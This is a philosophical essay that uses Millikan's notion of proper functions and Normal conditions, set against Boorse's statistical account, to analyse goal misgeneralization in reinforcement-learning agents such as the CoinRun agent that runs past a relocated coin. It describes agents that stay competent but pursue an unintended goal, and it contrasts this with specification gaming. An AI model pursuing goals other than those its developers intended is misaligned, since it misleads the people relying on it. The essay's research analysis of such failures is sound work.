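# Millikan's Normal conditions and statistically typical inputs: two readings of goal misgeneralization

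## What are proper functions, distribution shift and goal misgeneralization?

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level.

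Machine learning researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skill at running and jumping but now used it to pursue the wrong goal. Saying that the agent malfunctioned presupposes that it has a function, and also some account of what it takes to perform a function or fail at it. Philosophers of biology have several such accounts. Ruth Millikan's allows that an item can fail even though nothing is wrong with it, because its surroundings lack something that was present in the surroundings of earlier items of its kind. The CoinRun agent may fit that description, depending on what a function is.

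### Three accounts of function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Nearly everyone agrees that pumping is its function and the noise is not, but they disagree about what makes pumping the function.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough definition of an item's proper function based on the item's history. The definition has two branches. On the main one, an item A has F as a proper function if A is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that performed F partly because of properties A has copied from them, and if A exists because of those performances. For example, pumping blood is a proper function of hearts because ancestral hearts pumped blood, this helped their owners survive and reproduce, and today's hearts exist partly as a result. The noise those hearts made did not help in this way, so making noise is not a proper function of hearts.

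The other branch covers items that may have no useful ancestors. Such an item gets its function from the device that produced it, when that device performs its own function by producing items of this sort. In their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Millikan, Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) give the example of the chameleon, whose pigment-changing mechanism has the function of matching the skin to the surface beneath it. A particular skin pattern then has the function of hiding the animal, even if no chameleon has displayed it before.

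Copying plus a useful effect is too weak a requirement, since each stage of any self-repeating cycle would meet it. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan therefore also requires a contrast: the lineage must have survived because of a correlation between the trait and the effect. Roughly, the trait must have won out over actual competitors because of what it did.

A thing's proper function depends on its history rather than its present structure. Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person that has just come together by cosmic accident. The thing in its chest would circulate blood as well as any heart does, but on her account it would have no proper function. She accepts this result and likens the double's organs to fool's gold. Conversely, a diseased heart may be unable to pump, yet pumping is still its function, because its ancestors brought it about by pumping.

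Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, starts from a different question. He denies that the function of a natural item explains why the item is there. What it helps to explain, he argues, is how some larger system manages to do what it does. Suppose one wants to know how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body. One breaks that capacity down into simpler capacities of the parts, organized as in a flow chart, and the heart's capacity to pump turns up in the breakdown. In Cummins's schema, an item *x* functions as a φ in a system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of the capacity of *s* to ψ, when two things hold:

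- *x* is able to φ in *s*;
- *A* gives an adequate account of how *s* is able to ψ, and does so partly by citing the ability of *x* to φ.

For the heart, φ is pumping and ψ is transport.

The schema does not completely rule out making noise as a function of the heart. Somebody could analyse the circulatory system's capacity to produce its characteristic sound, and that analysis could truthfully cite the heart's thumping. Cummins replies that an analysis is worthwhile when the capacities of the parts are simpler than the capacity of the whole and different from it in kind, so an account of one noise in terms of others explains very little. He admits that this makes how appropriate it is to speak of functions a matter of degree. His account also implies that a heart that can no longer pump no longer has the function of pumping, because an item must be capable of an activity for that activity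 to be its function.

Millikan thinks Cummins is mistaken about why things are there. If natural selection favoured a trait for some effect, that effect helped certain ancestors survive or reproduce, so it helps explain the existence of their descendants and those descendants' traits. But she does not treat Cummins's notion of function as a rival to hers, because his explains how a system works and hers explains why its parts are there, and biologists have a use for both.

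In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues criticize Millikan's definition along with those of Karen Neander, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith. All four tie a function to a past effect on fitness that is supposed to explain the trait. Christie and colleagues argue that it does so only under restrictive assumptions, chiefly a uniform selective environment. Where selection feeds back on the relative fitness of competing traits, knowing the circumstances in which a trait helped its bearers isn't enough to explain why it evolved. They also object that the definitions don't specify how much influence selection must have had. These objections are serious for a definition that includes the words "exists because", though Christie and colleagues grant that a past effect on fitness nearly always supplies some of the relevant information.

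The remaining account is statistical. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) wanted a value-free definition of disease, which required a definition of function. He proposes that a part's function is the contribution it typically makes to individual survival and reproduction within a reference class, which is an age group of one sex of a species. Hearts pump in practically every member of every such class and keep them alive by doing so. A single lucky case does not establish a function. If a squirrel's tail caught in a crack and held the animal back from the wheels of a car, defence against cars would not become a function of squirrel tails. A disease is an internal state that lowers the efficiency of some function below what is typical of the class, with the exact cut-off set by convention. A diseased heart keeps its function on Boorse's account, as it does on Millikan's, but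 on Boorse's it does so because other hearts in the class still pump.

A statistical standard of health changes with the population. If most members of an age group came to have weak hearts, a weak heart would be typical of the group and therefore healthy by that standard. Boorse sees this difficulty. Doctors count the thickening of the arteries with age as a disease although it affects whole age groups, and they also count lung irritation from polluted air as a disease. He handles the lung case by adding a clause that counts any limitation caused by the environment as a disease. A heart's proper function would not change in this way, at least not at once, because it depends on what ancestral hearts did, which is already settled.

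Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, disputes Boorse's claim that empirical facts alone determine who is healthy. The dispute is about medicine, but the reference class matters well beyond it, because something is typical only relative to a group, and somebody has to specify that group.

Millikan coined "proper function" as a technical term, using "proper" in its old sense of "one's own". She compares her definition to the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, which describes the substance itself, and she does not try to analyse what ordinary speakers or biologists mean by "function". Her definition has to be judged by what it helps explain. Whether part of a neural network has a proper function therefore depends on how it came to be there, not on whether people would ordinarily say it had a purpose.

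She also calls the notion "normative". In her usage, a norm is any measure from which actual cases can depart. A numerical average is a norm in this sense, and so is the regularity behind a weather forecast. Proper functions are neither averages nor regularities, but they too set a standard that an item can miss. Calling them normative implies no praise or blame. A tapeworm's suckers have a proper function even though they harm the host. Likewise, a component of an AI system could fail to perform its proper function, and everyone might be better off as a result.

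### Distribution shift and two ways to fail

The CoinRun agent is a neural network, which uses a large collection of adjustable numbers (its parameters) to turn the picture on the screen into a choice of action. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that lead to reward more probable. The training distribution gives the probability of each situation that can arise during training. The CoinRun training levels varied considerably, but the coin was always at the end.

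A distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains why a shift can do harm even when training went well. Two settings of a network's parameters can both score highly on the training data but lead to different behaviour on the test data. The training score gives no reason to prefer either, so which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters, and on inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. For example, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in training, and would lead to different behaviour only if the coin were moved.

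After a shift, a system may stop doing anything competent, which is a capability failure. In CoinRun, the agent would die or get stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

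In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the system stays competent after the shift but pursues something other than the intended goal, although training rewarded the right thing. Shah and colleagues produced it in the same agent by swapping the expert for a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this partner around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. The correct reward distinguishes such cases from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the system does what they rewarded. In CoinRun, only the coin brought any reward, so the designers had specified the reward correctly.

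"Competent" and "pursues" need some discipline, and the two groups supply it differently. Langosco and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did. Under the first, the system is an agent that pursues some reward function or other; *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is the probability of τ on that hypothesis, averaged over the candidate reward functions according to their prior weights. Under the second, it is a mere device that runs some policy without optimizing anything, and *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) is the corresponding average over devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal when its reward in the new environment is low and yet, on average over its trajectories there,

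*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ).

The reward function that training used is the intended objective, and the one that the behaviour appears to optimize is the behavioural objective.

Shah and colleagues want a definition that applies beyond reinforcement learning, and they add the condition that the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally propose that a system has a capability if a little tuning would make the system display it. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the system as doing the corresponding task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire it.

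Both definitions are about behaviour. A system can satisfy either one regardless of what happens inside it, and neither assigns a function to any component of the network, whether a unit, a direction or a circuit.

### Something wrong, or something missing?

On Millikan's account of function, the agent might pass the coin by because something in it has gone wrong or because something it relied on is missing. A deaf ear has the proper function of enabling its owner to hear, but it cannot perform that function because it is malformed. A honey bee's dance has the function of sending other bees to the nectar, and it has always needed an audience to do so. If the hive has no healthy workers to watch, the dance fails, though there may be nothing wrong with the dancer.

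A component of a network would be malformed if its own make-up differed from that of the items that performed the function. The CoinRun agent shows little sign of this, since moving the coin changed the levels but left the agent's parameters the same. This suggests that a condition was missing, but does not establish it. If some component had the function of bringing the agent to the coin, it may well have relied on the coin being at the end of the level. If its function was only to move the agent to the right, it still performed that function in the new levels, and no condition was missing. It is also possible that no component has the kind of history that a proper function requires.

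The argument depends on the difference between "Normal" and "typical", which people use interchangeably in everyday English. Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital N, for the way in which items of a kind performed their function in the past. Ryder and colleagues roughly define Normal conditions as those that a minimal, general explanation of this success must include. "Typical" means frequent or probable relative to a stated population, such as an age group of one sex of a species or the training distribution of an agent. Boorse uses lowercase "normal" in this statistical sense. A coin at the end of the level was as typical of CoinRun training as anything could be, but that does not settle whether it was a Normal condition for anything inside the agent.

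## What does Millikan mean by Normal conditions?

Claims about what a thing can do usually leave their limits unstated. A desk lamp gives light when someone presses the switch, but not when it is unplugged, under water or at 1000 degrees Fahrenheit. Philosophers often cover such exceptions with the phrase "under normal conditions". In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan complains that they rarely explain the phrase and that the obvious explanations fail. If it means the conditions under which the thing operates properly, the explanation is circular, because proper operation is what needs explaining. If it means the conditions under which an animal's design would serve it best, then normal conditions for a mouse include the absence of cats. She also rejects average conditions. She concludes that we have to look at history, specifically at the conditions mice were in when their dispositions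 helped them survive.

### From the lineage to the conditions

Millikan worked out her notion of Normal conditions in the first two chapters of her 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. Her definition begins with a lineage of copied items, such as human hearts, which she calls a reproductively established family. Roloff points out in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Millikan has to define these families so that they include malformed hearts and eyes, because otherwise these organs would have no function to fail at.

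The definition then needs an effect that helps explain why the lineage survived, and there is usually more than one. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan writes that most biological traits have a series of proper functions, each of which helps to bring about the next, and that no trait has a single function that is *the* function. The chameleon's pigment mechanism, for example, matches the skin to the surface beneath it, which hides the animal from predators. The Normal conditions for matching include working pigment cells, while those for hiding also include predators that hunt by sight. One therefore has to name the function before asking what its Normal conditions are.

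A Normal explanation is an account of how items of the family performed the function in the past. There can be several for the same function, some more detailed than others. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, quotes the book's definition of the "most proximate" one. For items of type *R* with function *F*, it is "the least detailed explanation possible" that does the following:

- it starts from some features of the structure of members of *R*;
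- it adds conditions that members of *R* were in when they actually performed *F*, and these must be uniform over as many of the historical cases as possible;
- it adds natural laws, and from all this it deduces, without gaps, that *F* results.

In outline:

structure of the items + conditions + natural laws ⟹ performance of *F*.

The Normal conditions are the second term on the left. They include everything the deduction needs, because the explanation must have no gaps, and nothing more, because it must be as sparing as possible. For the heart, Kingsbury lists a circuit of blood vessels leading to and from it and the electrical impulses that stimulate it. The colour of the blood would not be part of the explanation, even though the blood in nearly all those ancestral hearts was red.

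The most proximate explanation of pumping leaves out where the impulses come from and where the heart gets its oxygen, though a less proximate Normal explanation may include them. Roloff quotes another passage of the 1984 book, in which Millikan says that less proximate explanations also cover the "historically most usual origins" of the conditions in the most proximate one. Kingsbury takes the Normal conditions from the most proximate explanation alone. On that reading, a heart driven by an artificial pacemaker pumps under Normal conditions because the impulses reach it, even though no ancestral heart got its impulses from a battery.

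How far back the explanation goes can matter a good deal. Roloff discusses a case that the philosophers Garson and Papineau raised about learning from reward. When an action leads to a biological reward, the brain releases dopamine, a chemical messenger that strengthens the nerve connections that produced the action. Nicotine and amphetamines raise dopamine even when the action led to no such reward. The connections still grow stronger just as the most proximate Normal explanation describes, because that explanation requires only that dopamine be released. A less proximate explanation, which includes what used to release the dopamine, does not fit the drug case. Roloff concludes that the strengthening mechanism is sound but that its supporting conditions depart somewhat from the Normal ones. By Kingsbury's definition, no Normal condition is missing. Both descriptions are consistent with the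 same facts about the brain, so anyone who claims that a Normal condition is missing should state which Normal explanation they mean.

### Malformed items and missing conditions

Words, like ears, can be malformed. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan writes that a mispronounced word may still have the function of the word the speaker was copying, even if the listener misunderstands it. When a well-formed item fails because a supporting condition is missing, it fails, in her words, "through no abnormality" of its own. Roloff compares a broken coffee machine with a working one that has no coffee in it. Neither makes coffee, but in Millikan's terminology only the broken machine malfunctions.

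Whether something counts as a malformed item or a missing condition depends on which item's function is in question. Suppose a bee's dance fails because disease has damaged the other workers' wings. The wings themselves are malformed, but as far as the dance's function is concerned, healthy wings are a missing condition.

Millikan expects Normal conditions to be missing especially often for behaviour. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, she argues that an animal's behaviour performs its functions only with the help of things outside the animal. Digestion and circulation take place mostly inside, where other organs keep the temperature and nutrient supply steady, but an animal has much less control over its surroundings. Cognitive mechanisms exist largely to guide behaviour, so they depend on the outside world in the same way. Frequently, she writes, it is "the world that fails us", and even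 a healthy animal may have false beliefs, mistaken identifications and unsatisfied desires.

Millikan bases this argument on how such mechanisms work and offers it as a reason to "speculate" that cognition is unreliable. She doesn't count how often each sort of failure occurs, but she does explain how unreliable mechanisms could survive. A predator can miss its prey many times for each success because, unlike a heart or a kidney, it usually gets another chance, and many animals have more than one way of getting food. This is consistent with her definition of health, by which an animal is healthy if its parts can perform their functions adequately when the environment cooperates, so a healthy animal can still fail.

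### Why a new input need not be a missing condition

Normal conditions come from history, but they can include situations without a precedent because Millikan allows functions to be relational. An item has a relational proper function when it is supposed to produce something that bears a certain relation to something else. A chameleon's pigment mechanism, for example, is supposed to make the skin match whatever is underneath. Ancestral mechanisms helped chameleons survive by producing this match on many different surfaces, so a chameleon can be in Normal conditions on a surface whose pattern no chameleon has ever sat on. An animal that learns something new can also be in Normal conditions.

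The circumstances on each occasion make a relational function more specific. Millikan calls the surface under the chameleon the "adaptor". While the surface is brown, the mechanism has the *adapted* proper function of turning the skin brown, which it loses when the animal moves to a green leaf. The brown skin is an "adapted device", and its function of hiding the chameleon is a *derived* proper function. As Roloff explains, a product derives only those functions that its producer performs by first making the product.

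In *Biofunctions*, Millikan denies that being brown is a Normal condition for any of the chameleon's functions. The skin and the background could both have been another colour, as long as they matched. Kingsbury identifies this match between skin and background as the Normal condition for the skin pattern's function. Brown and green blotches will not hide a chameleon on a grey rock, except by accident, however many chameleons have had that pattern before.

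In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan gives a simpler case involving identical twins. One plays the violin and has calluses on the fingertips of the left hand, while the other plays the clarinet and has a callus on the right thumb. Each callus protects the tissue directly beneath it from persistent rubbing, and the explanation of how it does so is the same for both twins and for their ancestors, even if no ancestor played the clarinet.

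Learned dispositions can have functions in the same way. Millikan describes young sea otters that learn from their mothers what to eat. The learning mechanism has the relational function of producing a disposition to eat whatever the mother eats. An otter whose mother eats sea urchins therefore acquires a disposition with the derived function of getting it to collect and eat sea urchins, and likewise for an otter whose mother eats abalones. Neither disposition needs its own history of natural selection to have its function.

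Even under a relational description, a new input is harmless only if the Normal explanation works for it as it did for the old ones. If a chameleon's pigments cannot produce a certain shade of purple, a surface of that shade falls outside the explanation of how the skin comes to match. Millikan makes a related point about adding machines. A machine that adds by a general procedure handles every pair of numbers the same way, including pairs nobody has entered before. But if a machine looks up each sum in a huge stored chart, there is no general principle by which it gets the sums right, and no relational account of how it adds. The two machines could look the same from the outside until someone entered a pair missing from the chart.

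Garson thinks derived functions are a clumsy repair. On his reading, Millikan first denies functions to things that are not copies, then needs a further distinction to give them functions after all. Roloff replies that no repair is needed, because an adapted function is just a relational function described with the adaptor specified, and a derived function is a later part of the same job. If the pigment mechanism was selected for matching, it is supposed to produce brown on a brown branch. This reply is good where a producing mechanism with a relational function already exists. But, as Roloff acknowledges, the first appearance of a trait that no such mechanism produced has no function on this account.

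The boundary is less clear when the mechanism produces something defective. The 1984 book allows a product to have derived functions if it came about in a way that approximates "in some undefined degree" to the Normal way. Roloff defends this latitude because Millikan needs it for false beliefs. The function of belief-forming mechanisms is to produce true beliefs, so a false belief cannot have come about in a fully Normal way, but it still has a belief's functions. When a Normal condition is missing, a sound mechanism can therefore make a malformed product, which may be unable to do its own job. Millikan sets no limit on how far production can depart from the Normal way before the product has no function.

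### The bee dance in full

A honey bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a dance whose orientation depends on where the nectar is. Other workers watch the dance and fly off in the corresponding direction. Roloff sets out the functions of the mechanism that produces the dance, first in general and then for an occasion on which the nectar lies to the southeast:

| On every occasion | With nectar to the southeast |
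|---|---|
| Produce a dance that bears a certain relation to the location of the nectar | Produce this particular dance |
| Make other bees fly toward the nectar | Make them fly southeast |
| Bring in nectar | Bring in nectar |

The dance has the derived functions of making the other bees fly southeast and of bringing in nectar.

The Normal explanation can be put in symbols if one ignores distance and considers only direction. Let *θ* be the angle between the direction of the nectar and the direction of the sun, as seen from the hive, and let *φ* be the angle of the dance, measured in most species against gravity or some feature of the hive. For a given species there is a rule *f* that connects them. When the dancer's mechanism does its job,

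*φ* = *f*(*θ*).

The watching bees have mechanisms that turn the angle of the dance into a direction of flight by a second rule, *g*. The two rules evolved together, and *g* reverses *f*. The bees therefore fly in the direction

*g*(*φ*) = *g*(*f*(*θ*)) = *θ*,

which is where the nectar is. In Millikan's description there are three relations: between the dance and the nectar, between the dance and the flight, and, as a logical result of these, between the flight and the nectar. The explanation works for any direction the rules cover. No particular value of *θ* is among the Normal conditions, so nectar in an unprecedented place is not a missing condition. What the explanation does require is that *φ* = *f*(*θ*) hold for some nectar that is actually there.

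The dance mechanism's success also requires the presence of fellow workers in working order, which Millikan calls a historically normal condition. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, she adds moderate weather, pure enough air, no solar eclipse, and no bee traps or bee eaters between the hive and the nectar. The list has no obvious end, since any number of obstacles could stop a bee on the way. But a deduction without gaps has to rule them out, and a general condition that nothing blocks the route would presumably cover most of them.

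In Millikan's theory, an item can depend on many Normal conditions that it does not represent. The dance represents only one of its Normal conditions, the location of the nectar. Dances vary systematically with the nectar's direction, and the workers use that variation, but dances do not vary with the purity of the air. Ryder and colleagues make the same point about beavers, which slap their tails on the water to warn of danger. Oxygen is a Normal condition for the slap's success because the other beavers cannot flee without it, but the time and place of the slap vary with danger, not with oxygen.

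The same fact can be an achievement for one mechanism and a Normal condition for another. The dancer's job is to make the dance correspond to the nectar. For the workers that follow the dance, that correspondence must already hold for their own mechanisms to get them to nectar. The dancer's mechanism, in turn, relies on workers that respond as their ancestors did. If damage to the dancer makes her dance at the wrong angle, the dance is malformed and the workers lack a Normal condition. If she dances correctly but the nectar has dried up by the time the workers arrive, there may be nothing wrong with either the dancer or the workers.

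### Success by accident

Millikan describes several ways bees could still find nectar when the condition about its location does not hold. There might be nectar along the route but none at the spot the dance indicates. The nectar might be some way to the west of that spot, and a strong east wind might blow the bees off course to it. Or there might be a bee trap at the spot, whose owner would carry the bees to a good supply of nectar. In each case the dance has the effect it is supposed to have, but not in the way that explains why bees dance.

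Such an accident would not become a Normal condition even if it had led some ancestral bees to nectar. The explanation has to cover the bulk of past successes in a single way, and the accident would explain only a few lucky flights. Millikan doesn't say how many successes make up the bulk. If the same wind had blown during most of the successful flights, it would presumably belong in the explanation, and the rule that connects dances with nectar would have to allow for it.

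Kingsbury uses the example of a chameleon to show that a Normal condition is not strictly necessary for a function to be performed. Someone sees a bright green chameleon on a brown log, takes pity on it and moves it to a matching patch of grass. The pigment mechanism has helped the animal escape its predators by failing to match the log, which made the chameleon conspicuous enough to be rescued. A Normal condition is also not sufficient by itself, since a heart with a full circuit of vessels still does not pump without electrical impulses.

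The accident may also occur earlier, when an item is produced. Ryder and colleagues report an example from Millikan's exchange with the philosopher Karen Neander, in which someone infers from mistaken evidence that Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. Millikan's point is that whatever uses the belief works equally well however it arose. A bee with a damaged dance mechanism could likewise happen to dance at the right angle. The workers would still find the nectar in the Normal way, by following a dance that corresponds to its location.

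## Why are Normal conditions not the typical ones?

Bigger fish eat most little fish. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan uses this fact to distinguish what is Normal for an animal from what usually happens to it. The ethology of little fish, the study of their natural behaviour, covers how they escape, not how they get eaten, because only the ones that escaped for long enough left descendants.

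The same essay explains that Millikan capitalized "Normal" in her 1984 book as a reminder that the norms she had in mind were ideals rather than averages. An example from *Biofunctions* illustrates roughly what she means by "ideal". The circuit diagram that comes with a washing machine represents how the designers meant the machine to work, though the machine in somebody's kitchen may not work that way. She doesn't mean the best circumstances imaginable. For a mouse, those might include a drug in its drinking water that stopped its cells from ageing, but such a drug isn't part of the mouse's Normal conditions because no mouse has ever owed its survival to one.

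### Rare successes

Millikan repeats a rumour that human babies go into instant hibernation when they fall into very cold water. This reflex can have saved very few babies. But if it saved enough of them for natural selection to fix the genes responsible, it has a proper function, and very cold water is among the Normal conditions for performing that function, although hardly any baby ever encounters it. If the reflex never saved anyone and arose only as a side effect of something else, it has no function. In *Biofunctions* Millikan treats the reflex as a fact, and adds that selection may have favoured it in some wider group of species to which humans belong. The argument doesn't depend on the rumour being true, only on the possibility that a trait can perform its function very seldom and still exist because of those few performances.

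Two further cases, wild seeds and green turtles, come from a part of *Biofunctions* that deals with Cummins's notion of function rather than Millikan's own. Cummins's schema needs a capacity to analyse, and for living things Millikan suggests the capacity to survive and reproduce. It also needs the conditions in which an organism exercises that capacity. She cannot appeal to "healthy" or "undamaged" organisms, because she has not yet defined those words. Instead, she starts with the organisms that did reproduce and looks for what their histories had in common. In some species these are one in hundreds or thousands, and the conditions that matter for them may "stray very far from average conditions". Most wild seeds land on infertile ground, but the ones that reproduce are regularly ones that landed on fertile ground. Few green turtle hatchlings find a gap between the hungry birds on their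 dash for the sea, but the survivors regularly did.

Millikan remarks that this procedure parallels an analysis by proper functions. A Normal explanation also deals only with successes, so a gap between the birds can be a Normal condition for the turtle's dash even if few turtles find one. In the same way, a route without bee eaters is a Normal condition for the bee's dance.

Averages also depend on the reference population, and a careless choice of population can give badly misleading results. Millikan points out in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that average conditions in the universe are those of nearly empty space at nearly absolute zero. The problem remains if we average only over the conditions mice are in. Suppose somebody tossed every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. The average mouse would then be in a vacuum, so exploding would be the main thing Amos is disposed to do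 "under normal conditions", even though nothing about him or his surroundings had changed.

Millikan made a similar argument about the mind in *Biosemantics* (1989), an essay on what connects a representation with the thing it represents. Many philosophers had supposed that the two go together reliably under certain favourable conditions, that these conditions fix what the representation is about, and that errors arise under other conditions. They then had to explain which conditions were favourable. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, she denied that they are the statistically typical ones because too many different situations are typical and the causes at work in them vary too much. The notes give the example of a red face, which may come from sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment, none of which is unusual.

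Millikan's answer starts from what the users of a representation need. Cautious animals give many false alarms. Suppose that nine out of ten slaps of a beaver's tail are false alarms. A slap then usually accompanies something harmless, and a theory based on typical causes would have trouble connecting it with danger. But diving helps the beavers only when the danger is real, and past successes of that kind explain why beavers slap their tails and why other beavers respond.

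### Two frequencies and an explanation

These cases involve three questions that the phrase "normal conditions" runs together. Let *S* mean that an item performs its function on some occasion, and let *C* mean that a certain condition holds on that occasion. One can then ask for

- *P*(*C*), the proportion of all occasions on which the condition holds;
- *P*(*C* | *S*), the proportion of successful occasions on which it holds;
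- whether *C* belongs in the explanation of how the item came to perform its function.

Only the last of these decides whether *C* is a Normal condition, and the answer to it is not a frequency.

An invented example shows how the three differ. In some ancestral generation, a plant sheds 1,000 seeds. Fifty land on fertile soil, and ten of these grow. None of the other 950 do. Red stones in the area have no effect on the soil or the seeds. Of the 1,000 seeds, 800 lie near red stones, including eight of the ten that grow. All the seeds have air around them.

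| Condition | *P*(*C*) | *P*(*C* \| *S*) | Part of the explanation of growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile soil | 0.05 | 1 | Yes |
| Red stones nearby | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| Air | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Fertile soil is rare but Normal, because the deduction that a Normal explanation requires would fail without nutrients in the soil. The deduction needs other conditions too, since forty seeds on fertile ground did not grow, perhaps because they had no rain or something ate them. The red stones are typical of the seeds in general and of the successful ones, but they are not Normal. The deduction works as well without them, so the least detailed explanation leaves them out.

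Looking only at *P*(*C*) gives the wrong answer about both the soil and the stones. It makes infertile ground, with a frequency of 95 per cent, the standard condition for a seed and fertile soil an anomaly. Considering only the successful seeds corrects the error about the soil, but not the one about the stones.

A statistician would have a better idea, which is to ask whether seeds near red stones do better than seeds in general. By Bayes' theorem,

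*P*(*S* | *C*) / *P*(*S*) = *P*(*C* | *S*) / *P*(*C*).

The ratio correctly singles out fertile soil rather than red stones. For fertile soil it is 1/0.05, or 20, so a seed on fertile soil is twenty times as likely to grow as a seed chosen at random. For red stones it is 0.8/0.8, or 1, because one per cent of seeds grew both near stones (8 of 800) and elsewhere (2 of 200).

The ratio also fails to show that air matters. Every seed had air, so the ratio is again 1, although no seed would have grown without it. Comparing frequencies can detect only conditions that varied, and some of the most important conditions for a function never did. The ratio can also make an irrelevant condition look important. If red stones happened to be more common on fertile ground, seeds near them would do better than average, though the stones did nothing to help. One could correct for this by comparing equally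 fertile patches with and without stones. But if every fertile patch had red stones and no other patch did, there would be nothing to compare, and somebody would have to move the stones, as Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin in CoinRun.

Some conditions have always occurred together, so even a complete record of past occasions can't show which of them are Normal. Millikan writes that a proper function of the semicircular canals, the balance organs of the inner ear, is to help keep us upright in a gravitational field, and not just in a field of one G, the strength of gravity at the earth's surface. Every ancestor who stayed upright with their help did so at one G, so "there was gravity" and "there was gravity of one G" were true on exactly the same occasions and had the same frequencies. She nevertheless holds that people walking on the moon use their canals for what the canals were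 designed to do, because the explanation of how the canals work doesn't depend on the particular strength of the field. Physiologists would have to confirm that it doesn't, but if they did, gravity would be a Normal condition and a strength of one G would not.

The principle behind this, which Millikan calls the descriptive generality requirement, is that one should describe a function, and how an item performs it, in the most general terms that explain the performance. In another example, which she takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, fruit flies that live under heat stress for many generations develop thicker skins, which would also protect them from cold. Both philosophers say that the function of the thick skin is insulation, even though every fly that benefited was in danger from heat. Including heat in the description would be like saying that a car was wrecked because it left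 an *asphalt* road and hit an embankment, when it would have been wrecked whatever the road was made of.

### The statistical account at its best

Few philosophers have held the simple view discussed so far, which equates normal conditions with frequent ones. Boorse counts only contributions to survival and reproduction as functions, which rules out the fate of most little fish. He also counts organisms rather than single performances. A university handout on Millikan's theory, *Meaning Lecture 8*, observes that the purpose of sperm is to fertilize an ovum, although very few of them do. Boorse can accept this, because he identifies a function with what a kind of part typically contributes across the members of a reference class, not with what the typical sperm achieves. Among men of reproductive age, sperm typically contribute to reproduction, even though nearly every individual sperm fails.

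Boorse also doesn't require a part to be active all the time. He defines health as the readiness of each part to perform its functions on typical occasions with at least typical efficiency, so an eye that sees nothing in a dark room can still be healthy. The baby's reflex is harder for his account to handle. It may be ready in every infant, but it helps hardly any of them survive, so its contribution isn't typical of the class. Boorse could reply that the reflex has no function in modern human infants, which is defensible because it almost never does anything for them.

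The phrase "typical occasions" raises another problem. A heart should pump faster during a run than during sleep, so the standard for a heart has to vary with the situation. In a 2010 paper, Kingma argued that this puts Boorse in a dilemma. If he ignores situations, he cannot describe functions whose proper level rises and falls. If he compares each part with what is typical in its situation, then a liver that fails after a dose of poison counts as healthy, because livers typically fail when poisoned. This problem is related to the one about diseases that affect a whole age group.

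Garson and Piccinini (2014), in *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations*, answer Kingma with a revised version of Boorse's theory. Roughly, it has four parts:

- a function is a non-negligible contribution to survival or inclusive fitness (an organism's success in passing on its genes, both directly and through relatives), when the trait does contribute;
- the situations appropriate for performing a function are the typical ones among those in which the trait contributes;
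- an appropriate rate of functioning is one that makes an adequate contribution in such situations;
- a dysfunction is an inability to perform a function at an appropriate rate in appropriate situations.

The poisoned liver now correctly counts as dysfunctional if the poison has ruined it, because it could not do its work even in the situations where livers typically help their owners.

In the symbols above, Garson and Piccinini have replaced *P*(*C*) with *P*(*C* | *S*), where *S* now means that the trait makes its contribution. This handles most of Millikan's examples. Fertile soil is an appropriate situation for a seed because all the seeds that grew were on it. A sound seed on bare rock has no dysfunction because it could grow in an appropriate situation, and Millikan would also find no fault in it. The same reasoning covers the turtles and Amos. In Amos's case, the dispositions of a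 mouse in outer space do nothing for its survival, so the unlucky majority are not counted.

The revised theory can accommodate even the baby's reflex. An earlier abstract of the paper, in the blog post *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance*, defined functions as "typical contributions to survival or reproduction". The published version replaces "typical" with "non-negligible". The reflex makes the difference between life and death for a baby in freezing water, so its contribution there is not negligible. Measured over the whole population, the contribution is minute and would not qualify, but the proviso "when the trait does contribute" favours measuring it only on the occasions when the reflex helps.

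By this point the two sides are close. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan suggests that we consider the conditions in which mice "found themselves when their dispositions actually aided survival". Garson and Piccinini's appropriate situations are the typical situations in which a trait contributes to survival or inclusive fitness. Their formula differs from Millikan's in requiring that the situations be typical and in using the present tense where hers uses the past.

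### Explanation versus frequency

In Millikan's theory, a condition must have been frequent among past successes to be Normal, but frequency is not enough. A Normal explanation must cover most past successes, so it cannot include a condition that was missing from many of them. If *C* is Normal, then *P*(*C* | *S*) must have been close to 1 over the historical cases. The reverse does not hold, as gravity of exactly one G shows.

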